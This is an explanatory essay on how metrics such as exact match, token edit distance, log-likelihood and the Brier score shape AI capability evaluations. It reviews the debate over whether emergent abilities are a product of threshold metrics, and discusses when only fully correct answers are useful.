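# Linear and threshold metrics in AI capability evaluations, and when exact accuracy is the metric that matters

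## What the two kinds of metric measure

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs a set of tasks, such as adding numbers, answering exam questions or repairing faulty software. The result depends on both the model and the metric, the rule that turns each answer into a number. Some metrics give partial credit to answers that are close to correct, while others give credit only to answers that are correct in every part. A series of models that improves steadily on the first kind of metric may seem to make no progress and then improve suddenly when the same answers are scored with the second kind.

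*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators should first settle the reason for a test, because the purpose shapes the scoring. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and split each into the phenomenon it is meant to capture, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match with the right answer. In practice, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching, and 40.7% used nothing else. Scores that allow partial credit against a known answer appeared in 20.9%, and only 0.9% used them alone.

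### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word piece or a group of digits. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the answer so far. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to these probabilities.

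An evaluator can score either the text a model produces or the probabilities the model assigns to possible text. The probabilities hold more information, but independent evaluators often have access only to the text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities.

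### Scoring the text

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) uses the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724 as a test case. Suppose that each digit is one token and that three models answer 9724, 9725 and 2724.

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that are correct in every part, so an answer with a single error scores zero. Token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so lower is better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, adapted this metric from the Levenshtein distance, which counts the same edits on characters.

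| Output | Exact match | Token edit distance | Digits correct | Distance from the true sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 9725 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 2724 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 7,000 |

When the correct answer is 9724, exact accuracy and edit distance each give 9725 and 2724 the same score, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 7,000. Berti and colleagues criticize edit distance as a measure of arithmetic because it counts the wrong digits but ignores their place value.

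The count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. PaLM, Qwen and early Llama models give each digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models have tokens for every one-, two- and three-digit number. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, which would split 9724 into 972 and 4. An answer of 9814 would then contain two wrong digits but only one wrong token, and its exact-match score would be zero with either tokenizer.

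A weakness of exact match is that someone must decide in advance which answers count as the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that the score is only as good as the list of accepted answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, reports that exact match rejected "the entire limb" because the key read "entire_limb". Giving nine such questions an explicit set of options and rerunning the models, still under exact match, reduced the failures attributed to reasoning from 168 to 77, out of roughly 3,000 model-question pairs. The difference came from spelling and punctuation, so exact match can mark an answer wrong even when its content is right.

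When a question has many possible right answers, evaluators often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, which a person or a second model applies to the answer. Rubrics are one way to give partial credit, a score between zero and full for an answer that is only partly right. For the sum above, a marker who checks column by column would give both wrong answers 0.75. A marker who gives half credit to anything within 1% of the truth would give 9725 half a point and 2724 nothing. Both rules are defensible, but they rank the answers differently. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, concluded that 346 of its questions did not fit a pass/fail choice even with expert judges, and had a language model award graded credit instead.

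Partial credit does not always rise in even steps. In *SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy benchmark, a model that selects two of the three correct options earns two thirds of a point, but selecting any wrong option reduces the score to zero. Vietnam's 2025 school examinations include questions with four statements to judge, and the official scheme gives less credit for partly correct answers than 0.25 points per correct statement would. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares the two schemes. On the History exam, using the official scheme instead of equal points per statement moved a model from the 90th percentile of human candidates to the 77th.

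### Scoring the probabilities

The log-likelihood of the correct answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For an answer of several tokens it is a sum:

log P(answer | question) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

Here L is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of the correct token given the question and the correct tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the digits of 9724 the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Their product is about 0.45, and the log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, is about −0.79. If we sample from the model, it will write 9724 in about 45% of attempts, ignoring the chance that it adds further digits. The log-likelihood is the same whether a given attempt produces 9724, 9725 or 2724, because it is computed from the model's probabilities for the correct digits.

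Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the same probabilities but varies continuously with them. When each question has two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option, averaged over questions, and lower is better. If the options are 9724 (correct) and 2724, and the model puts 0.51 on 9724, the grade is 1 and the Brier score is 0.24. At 0.49, the grade is 0 and the Brier score is 0.26.

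Evaluators obtain the probabilities for the multiple-choice grade in different ways, so even this metric is less uniform than its definition suggests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual methods. In cloze scoring, the evaluator appends each option to the question separately and compares log-likelihoods, so the model is never shown the options together. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the most probable letter is the answer. Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with cloze prompts and 72.4% with lettered ones, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, which is close to chance.

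### Linear and continuous are different properties

A linear metric changes roughly in proportion to the per-token error, the probability that a model gets one token of the answer wrong. Assume for simplicity that this error is the same for all four digits of 9724 and that mistakes are independent. If the error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected number of wrong digits also halves, from 0.8 to 0.4. Token edit distance is therefore approximately linear, though not exactly, because a model may also add or drop digits. The chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.8⁴ to 0.9⁴, or from 41% to 66%. Exact match follows the probability of getting each token right, raised to the power of the answer's length. Schaeffer and colleagues start from this relationship to explain sudden jumps.

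Continuity is a separate property from linearity. A metric is continuous if a tiny change in the probabilities cannot make the score jump. In the two-option example, multiple-choice grade went from 0 to 1 when the probability on 9724 rose by only 0.02, because it is a step function. The Brier score barely changed because it is continuous, but it is not linear, since it squares the difference between each probability and the outcome.

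Nonlinearity and discontinuity are different properties. The abstract by Schaeffer and colleagues groups them, contrasting "nonlinear or discontinuous" metrics with "linear or continuous" ones, but their main diagram separates them. Exact match shows why the distinction matters. Averaged over many sampled answers, the score follows a smooth but steep curve. On a single question under greedy decoding, the curve becomes a step, because the score flips as soon as the last remaining wrong digit becomes less likely than the right one.

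| Metric | How the score responds as the model improves | Can it jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Token edit distance, averaged over sampled answers | Roughly in proportion to the per-token error | No |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | Nearly in proportion while the error is small | No |
| Brier score, two options | With the square of the probability on the wrong option | No |
| Exact match, averaged over sampled answers | With a power of the per-token probability | No |
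| Exact match, greedy decoding, one question | Not at all until every token leads | Yes |
| Multiple-choice grade, one question | Not at all until the correct option leads | Yes |

Exact match and multiple-choice grade are threshold metrics, which give full credit at or above a threshold and none below it. Exact match gives credit only for a complete answer, and multiple-choice grade only when the correct option ranks first. Averaging over many questions smooths the score, because answers to different questions reach the threshold at different times. But on any one question, a small improvement below the threshold does not change the score. Under a continuous metric, even a steep one, the same improvement changes the score slightly, and an evaluator with enough data can detect the change.

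### Two jobs for one number

Evaluators may use a metric to judge whether a model's output is good enough to use, or to track the model's progress and forecast its later performance. For the first purpose, the quantity they want to know (the target) is often the rate of fully correct answers, which exact match measures directly. For the second, they may prefer a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the target because it is easier to measure, smoother or available earlier. For example, when two partly trained models both score zero on exact match, their log-likelihoods may show that one is much closer to the correct answer.

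According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihood scoring is more common during pretraining, when a model has not yet learned to answer in a question-and-answer format, and exact match is standard in post-training. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) includes a version of each benchmark that records only the probability of the correct answers, in the expectation that this will track a model's quality without a count of right and wrong answers.

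The best metric for one purpose can be poor for the other. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct answers to two questions, and a second model assigns 0.3 to both. Their average log-likelihoods are equal, but when answers are sampled, the first model will be right half the time and the second 30% of the time, a difference that matters to anyone who has to rely on the answers.

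### How the question arose

The dispute over the choice of metric began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then performance rose sharply. Wei and colleagues raised the possibility that exact match on long answers makes small, steady gains look like a jump. They thought this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later that the researchers' choice of metric had produced the apparent jumps. The difference between linear and continuous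 metrics matters most for the classification tasks. Errors can't compound over a string of tokens when the answer is a single choice, so the non-linearity of exact match cannot explain a jump there, but the discontinuity of the multiple-choice grade metric might. Berti and colleagues doubt that this settles the question, and cite later work in which jumps remained under the Brier score.

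## How requiring every part to be right turns steady progress into a sharp rise

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the apparent jumps with a short mathematical model. They start from scaling laws, the repeated finding that a network's average error on unseen data (its test loss) falls smoothly as a power of its size, training data or computing budget. They then calculate how scores on two different metrics would change if the loss on a task fell in the same way.

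### From loss to accuracy

Let N be the number of parameters in a model. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Assume that it falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Here c is the size at which the loss equals 1, and α sets how fast the loss falls. Undoing the logarithm gives p, the probability of a correct token:

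p = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

The expected edit distance adds up the errors instead:

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, because their argument holds for any smooth fall in the loss. The table applies the formulas to a five-token answer. Its second column gives model sizes as multiples of the model in the first row, assuming that the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of model size (α = −0.5).

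| Probability of a correct token, p | Model size | Loss per token | Accuracy, p⁵ | Expected errors, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 183 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 4,800 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The same gain in p raises accuracy much more when p is already high. On a five-token answer, raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.3 percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 3.4 points. Both changes reduce the expected number of errors by 0.05. For an answer of L tokens, a small percentage change in p changes accuracy by about L times that percentage. If p rises by 1%, from 0.9 to 0.909, accuracy rises by about 5% on five tokens and about 22% on twenty.

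A model a tenth the size of the one in the first row would have a p of 0.11, barely better than the one-in-ten chance of guessing a digit correctly. It would make 4.4 errors per answer and get about 2 answers in 100,000 fully right. A tenfold increase in size would remove almost two of those errors but raise accuracy to only 3%.

Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of model size. Requiring five correct tokens instead of one multiplies the exponent in the formula by five, which has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor (25, if α = −0.5). On the logarithmic axis, the five-token curve is therefore the one-token curve shifted to models 25 times larger, and it rises no more steeply. The flat start of the one-token curve may lie among models too small for anyone to bother testing, but the flat start of the five-token curve lies among models that researchers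 do test, so the ability seems to appear suddenly.

How abrupt the rise looks depends on α. At α = −0.5, a model has to grow about 480-fold for accuracy to climb from 10% to 90%, so the rise is gradual. Slides from a Stanford reading group on Schaeffer and colleagues, dated March 2026, give a much sharper example, but they use an exponent of 10, at which doubling a model's size would divide its loss by about 1,000. According to the slides, the whole argument depends on an underlying scaling law. The known laws describe average loss over large bodies of data, and the loss on the digits of a sum may not fall as smoothly.

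### Testing the assumptions

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that errors at different tokens are independent and that every token has the same chance of error. They acknowledge that both assumptions are false but keep them because the resulting curves resemble the published jumps.

For a single question, the accuracy formula does not require tokens to be independent, because each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, as in the example of 9724. It does assume, by using p^L, that these probabilities are equal across positions and across questions. The edit-distance formula also assumes that p still applies after the model has written a wrong digit, although p describes only what the model does after correct ones.

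In practice, the parts are not equally likely to be right. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) measured accuracy digit by digit when Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B multiplied numbers of three to five digits. Both models did well on the first and last digits and poorly in the middle, and the dip deepened as the numbers grew longer. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found a class of additions on which a model always got the first three digits right and the fourth one wrong. One of the probabilities being multiplied is then zero, so exact-match accuracy is zero however good the model is at the other digits. An estimate based on the average share of correct digits would wrongly be above zero.

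Errors also follow patterns that depend on the question. *Close enough?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on two-digit multiplication, one of the tasks from 2023. The model did better on problems without carries than on those with them. Of 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even), compared with 44.4% expected by chance. If hard questions make errors more likely at several digits at once, errors will cluster in the same answers.

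How quickly accuracy falls as answers get longer depends on whether error rates vary between tokens and whether errors are correlated. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each token would get about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of hundred-token answers fully right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this kind of estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary prose, because errors concentrate in a few key tokens and the context determines most of the others. The exponent should then be closer to the number of key tokens than to the total number of tokens.

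*AI-rithmetic* (2026) partly defends independence along the same lines. It models addition as a left-to-right pass in which mistakes happen only at certain difficult positions, called close carries, with the same probability at each. To check this, the researchers selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries a model got right before its first mistake. Some models behaved as if they had the same independent chance of error at each close carry, though several were less likely to fail at the last one. For such models, a formula like p^L works if the exponent is the number of close carries, 15 in these problems, rather than the number of digits.

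On long repetitive tasks, accuracy seems to fall faster than it would if errors were independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on whole sequences stayed nearly perfect up to a characteristic length and then dropped towards zero more steeply than an exponential. The paper attributes the drop to earlier steps raising the error rate of later ones. Its fitted measure of this effect equals 1 when errors are independent and ranged only from 1.003 to 1.10, so even weak dependence matters over a long enough sequence.

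Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested a specific alternative. They suppose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two fitted parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible directions for an error. When q = 2 it reduces to

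accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

where c now stands for the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. An exponential curve that also passes through 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200, so the drop in the new formula is much more concentrated.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1). It fitted most of the data well, but the independent-error formula did not. The clearest failure was Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy followed no regular curve. The formula fitted again when the prompt specified a method of adding, which suggests that the model had been switching methods as the numbers grew.

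These studies of length show that p^L is a poor guide to exact numbers, but they don't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who hold the length fixed and vary the model. Accuracy would equal p only if errors always came together, so that each answer was entirely right or entirely wrong. Otherwise it remains a non-linear function of the average error, and correlation between errors can move it above or below p^L within certain bounds.

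### Checking the edit-distance formula

The derivation of L(1 − p) contains a mistake that is separate from the question of independence. In their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues count the positions where the answer and the target differ, add any insertions and deletions, and conclude that the number of mismatched positions is a lower bound on edit distance. But edit distance can be smaller than that number. If the target is 12345 and the model writes 23451, all five positions differ, but correcting the answer takes only two edits, inserting a 1 at the front and deleting the 1 at the end.

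For strings of equal length, the number of mismatches is in fact an upper bound on the edit distance, because substituting every wrong token always repairs the answer, though sometimes a shorter repair exists. The appendix also writes the expected distance as L(1 − ε), where ε is the probability of an error. It should be Lε, which agrees with the L(1 − p) in the main text.

L(1 − p) is an upper bound on the number of edits an answer needs, and it is close to the actual number when a model's mistakes are isolated substitutions. *AI-rithmetic* found that close-carry errors tend to leave the model's answer a small edit distance from the correct one. When a model drops or repeats a digit early on, every later digit shifts, and L(1 − p) overstates the number of edits needed.

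The tokenizer can also erase the difference between exact accuracy and token edit distance. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to add several numbers whose sum was below 1,000. About 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often the tens or hundreds digit, so most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. But Llama 3 represents each number below 1,000 as a single token, so any wrong answer in that range is one token edit from the right one, and the average token edit distance equals the share of wrong answers. To give partial credit, an evaluator would have to compare digits instead.

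### Three tests from 2023

The first experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two worked examples and then either multiplied two two-digit numbers or added two four-digit numbers. When the researchers scored the outputs by exact-match accuracy, larger models appeared to acquire the ability suddenly on problems with four- or five-digit answers, but when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size.

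Also roughly as predicted, accuracy fell about geometrically as the target grew from one digit to five, while edit distance grew about in proportion to the target's length. On larger test sets, the small models scored above chance even on accuracy.

Because the outputs were identical, only the metric can explain the difference between the two plots. It is harder to judge from four models whether the underlying progress was smooth. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, and OpenAI did not offer one near 13 billion parameters, where Wei and colleagues had seen the rise begin. Under the square-root law used above, 26-fold growth could raise accuracy from 10% to 64%, with no models in between to show the intermediate values. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent jumps. Having so few large models could also hide a real break in the edit-distance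 curve.

For the second test they turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. They could not query most of the model families with claimed emergent abilities, so they analyzed published results. To find candidates they used an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance across model sizes by a typical change between neighbouring sizes:

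emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes)

The emergence score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Four models scoring 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, from smallest to largest, get an emergence score of 3. Four models scoring 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.6 get 30, because nearly all of the gain comes in one step.

At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by this measure. In Wei's separate hand-annotated list, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39, and two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This fits the view that threshold metrics create jumps. However, if most BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause, so the evidence would be stronger with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use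 them.

Rescoring the same outputs avoids this problem, and the researchers could do this for LaMDA, a family of Google models, because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared, because they came from the discontinuity of multiple-choice grade rather than from p^L.

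In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergent abilities. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a cutoff, and for some cutoffs the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. They produced similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network labelled every character in a group correctly.

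The image experiments are the most conclusive of the three tests, although they prove the least about language models. They show by construction that a threshold can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that a threshold caused any particular jump reported elsewhere. None of the three tests predicted a model's score before it was trained. The paper's predictions are about how existing models' results would look under a different metric or a larger test.

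Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions. In a May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added a limitations section that opens by saying the paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he said of human-level general AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Their experiments did not attempt the forecasting this would require.

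### Straightening a curve after the fact

An objection raised on LessWrong, an online forum, also centres on the missing forecast. In a discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter noted that any monotone curve (one that never changes direction) becomes a straight line under a suitable change of scale. For instance, taking the fifth root of each accuracy in the table above gives p. A differently shaped curve would need a different transformation, but finding it after the results are in does not show that anybody could have used it beforehand.

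Another commenter asked which transformation a forecaster should have chosen without hindsight. Researchers had picked accuracy before they knew how it would change as models grew, and it often corresponds to what matters in practice. Token edit distance seemed to the commenter like a measure chosen for each task to remove a known jump.

A third participant replied that edit distance and the Brier score are not ad hoc. Someone who had never heard of emergence could still want to give a model credit for a nearly correct answer. When teachers mark answers only right or wrong, it may be because partial marking takes longer and they can't see the probabilities a student assigns to each possible answer.

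The history of the metrics supports this reply. Brier published his score in 1950 and Levenshtein his distance in 1965, so neither was designed to smooth language models' curves. The formula also leaves researchers little to adjust, because the answer's length fixes L before anyone sees the results. But Schaeffer and colleagues did choose which tasks to rescore, and with which metric, after others had reported the jumps. Their results support an explanation of those jumps, but testing how well it predicts would require new models or new tasks.

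The same participant offered such a test, predicting that most benchmarks would still show no discontinuities under these two measures. About two and a half years later, a sceptic in the thread asked what the measures had successfully predicted since 2023.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

On at least two well-known benchmarks, using the Brier score did not remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at intermediate points of their training on MMLU and C-Eval, two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and plotted results against pretraining loss (the error on the training text) instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level. The probability and the Brier score are continuous, so a step in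 the metric can't be the reason. This finding does not contradict the LaMDA result, which concerned other tasks and models, but it shows that the LaMDA result does not apply to every multiple-choice test.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei makes the same point with examples from BIG-Bench. When models transcribe text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink as model size increases. This is a problem for the first line of the derivation, which assumes a smooth loss. On another task, several metrics that award partial credit rose sharply at the same model size. Wei defends exact match mainly because, for many tasks, only the right answer is useful. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, also told Quanta Magazine (2024) that some jumps still appear with continuous metrics or on tasks that take only one step.

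*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. The models were tested on sums of a different length from those they had trained on. Their exact-match scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low, with few in between.

To test whether exact match had caused the split, the researchers replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, a close continuous counterpart because a single wrong token makes an exact match fail. The two clusters remained. If training can end in either of two distinct outcomes, a researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump that would appear at a different size in a second set of runs. Changing the metric will not smooth out that jump.

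## When only a fully correct answer is useful

People who rely on a model's answers care less about the shape of a scaling curve than about how useful a partly wrong answer is. For some tasks, only a fully correct answer is useful. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, a program that crashes on its first line does nothing, and an accountant has to trace the error in a total whether it is off by 1 or by 7,000.

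Sometimes an answer's usefulness changes gradually with its quality. An estimate of a journey time becomes slightly less useful with every minute it is off. A draft translation saves less work the more sentences the translator has to rewrite, and a change that cuts a program's running time by 20% saves twice as much time as one that cuts it by 10%.

Many jobs combine the two, so that work below a minimum standard has no value and better work above it is worth more. The faster program is worthless if it returns wrong results, and a draft translation can be so poor that starting again takes less time than correcting it. Let e be the share of an answer that is wrong, and m the largest share that the user can tolerate:

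step: usefulness = 1 if e = 0, otherwise 0

slope: usefulness = 1 − e

slope with a minimum: usefulness = 1 − e if e ≤ m, otherwise 0

Suppose one model gets half its answers fully correct and a fifth of each remaining answer wrong, while another gets a tenth of every answer wrong. Both have an average error of 10%. If usefulness falls linearly with error, both models score 0.9. If only a fully correct answer is useful, the first model scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. If usefulness falls linearly but answers with more than 15% error are worth nothing, the first model still scores 0.5, because its flawed answers have 20% error, and the second scores 0.9. An evaluator can calculate usefulness from the average error alone only in the first of these three cases.

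The error also has to be in units that matter to the user. Berti and colleagues criticize edit distance with an example in which the correct number is 9724. Edit distance gives both 9725 and 2724 three quarters of the credit, because each has one wrong digit. That is too generous if the number is an order number, since both answers are useless. If it is a budget estimate, 9725 is as good as right and 2724 is badly misleading, so the two should not get the same score.

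### Partial credit for a sum

Wei defends exact match with the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23. That person wants only 38. Wei grants that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but argues that partial credit for 37 does not help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* presents the opposite intuition, that some wrong answers are better than others, in explaining the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. For 100 + 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. But the metric that senior author Sanmi Koyejo describes in the article counts correct digits, so 376 and 878 would get the same score, even though 376 is much closer to the correct answer, 378.

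A person asked for 15 + 23 could add correctly to get 38, then swap the digits and write 83. Neither counting correct digits nor measuring numerical distance gives that answer much credit, which supports Wei's complaint that the rules for partial credit are arbitrary.

Wei also worries about incentives. Researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so he regards a benchmark as essentially an "optimization function" for them. If near misses earn credit, a team could improve its score for some time without its model getting many more sums right.

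A graded score can still be informative when the goal is a fully correct answer. A teacher who accepts only 42 for 17 + 25 learns more from an answer of 32, which suggests that the pupil forgot to carry, than from −2.591. Wei accepts this in principle, and writes that a smooth proxy would matter a great deal if it could predict exact accuracy.

Researchers also had reasons for choosing accuracy that have little to do with usefulness. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, points out that automatic tests make new systems easy to evaluate because they are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. Checking a sum against an answer key is easier still. The popularity of exact scoring is therefore weak evidence that nearly correct answers are useless to users.

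### Hurdles and chains of steps

According to the Stanford reading group's slides on Schaeffer and colleagues, it is unclear whether many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a reason for this doubt in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory).

Barak starts with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can reach rises steadily with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For example, suppose the athlete's jump heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Raising the average jump from 80 to 90 centimetres increases the chance of clearing the hurdle from almost nothing to 2%, while raising it from 95 to 105 increases the chance from 16% to 84%.

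The analogy so far supports Schaeffer and colleagues, because a coach with a tape measure would have seen the steady progress. But Barak does not think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get several things right. In a long chain of reasoning, the model has to solve the steps in order, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. The success rate on the whole chain therefore rises sharply, as it does when a model has to get every digit of a sum right.

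An evaluator can give partial credit for a sum with three of four digits correct, but one invalid step in a proof can leave the conclusion unproven, whatever the marking scheme. This argument for exact accuracy is weaker when a model can notice and undo its own mistakes, because a wrong step then wastes time but doesn't necessarily ruin the result.

To give partial credit for steps, an evaluator also has to know what the steps are. Barak argues that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before they have solved it. An evaluator can still invent a list of milestones, but a model that solves the task another way may miss many of them.

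In some tasks, progress does not appear in the answers. Barak describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained networks on parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. The answer is a single bit, so it cannot be partly right. The error and the loss both fell abruptly during training, while the weights on the relevant features changed more gradually. A researcher had to look inside the network to measure this gradual progress. Someone who only wanted correct answers would have gained little from the early progress.

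### The cost of checking and repair

A user who can correct an answer may get some value even from a wrong one. Suppose that doing a job by hand costs 100 and checking a finished job costs 10. System A does the job perfectly 60% of the time and otherwise produces nothing usable. System B always gets 90% of the job right and 10% wrong. If the user checks every job and repairs the faulty ones, then

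average cost = cost of checking + share of faulty jobs × cost of repairing one

For A, the average cost is 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50, because the user has to do each failed job by hand. Every job B does has a fault, so its average cost depends on how hard the fault is to find. If the fault is easy to find and costs 15 to fix, the average cost is 10 + 15 = 25. If the user can tell that something is wrong but not where, they have to redo the whole job, and the cost is 10 + 100 = 110, compared with 100 without B.

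| Situation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost if B's fault is easy to find | 50 | 25 |
| Average cost if nobody can locate B's fault | 50 | 110 |
| Usable work if nobody checks and only perfect work will do | 60% | 0% |

Exact accuracy is 60% for A and zero for B in all three situations, so it ranks A higher each time. That ranking is correct in the second and third situations but wrong in the first. The average share of work done correctly is 60% for A and 90% for B, which ranks them correctly only in the first. B is cheaper if finding and fixing its fault costs less than 40. If some faults cost 15 to fix and the rest force the user to start again, B is cheaper when more than about 71% of its faults are fixable.

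The example assumes that checking always reveals whether a job is faulty and costs the same for both systems. In practice, A's failures may be obvious at a glance, while a reviewer may miss the one fault in an otherwise sound job from B, and the faulty work would then go into use.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, made a similar calculation for professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. On a set of 220 tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's version. The researchers assumed that a professional would try the model once, review the result and redo the whole task if the result was not good enough:

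expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

Here w is the model's win rate, the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred its work to a human professional's. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5% and slowed the work to 0.87 times the speed of working by hand. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and made the work 1.12 times as fast. If we ignore the few minutes the model needs, it saves time only when its win rate exceeds 109/404, or 27%. At 29.1%, o4-mini was just above this threshold and made the work 1.02 times as fast.

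Trying the model repeatedly before giving up raised GPT-5's figure to 1.39 but lowered GPT-4o's to 0.46, because every attempt requires another review. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too harsh on the models, since a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

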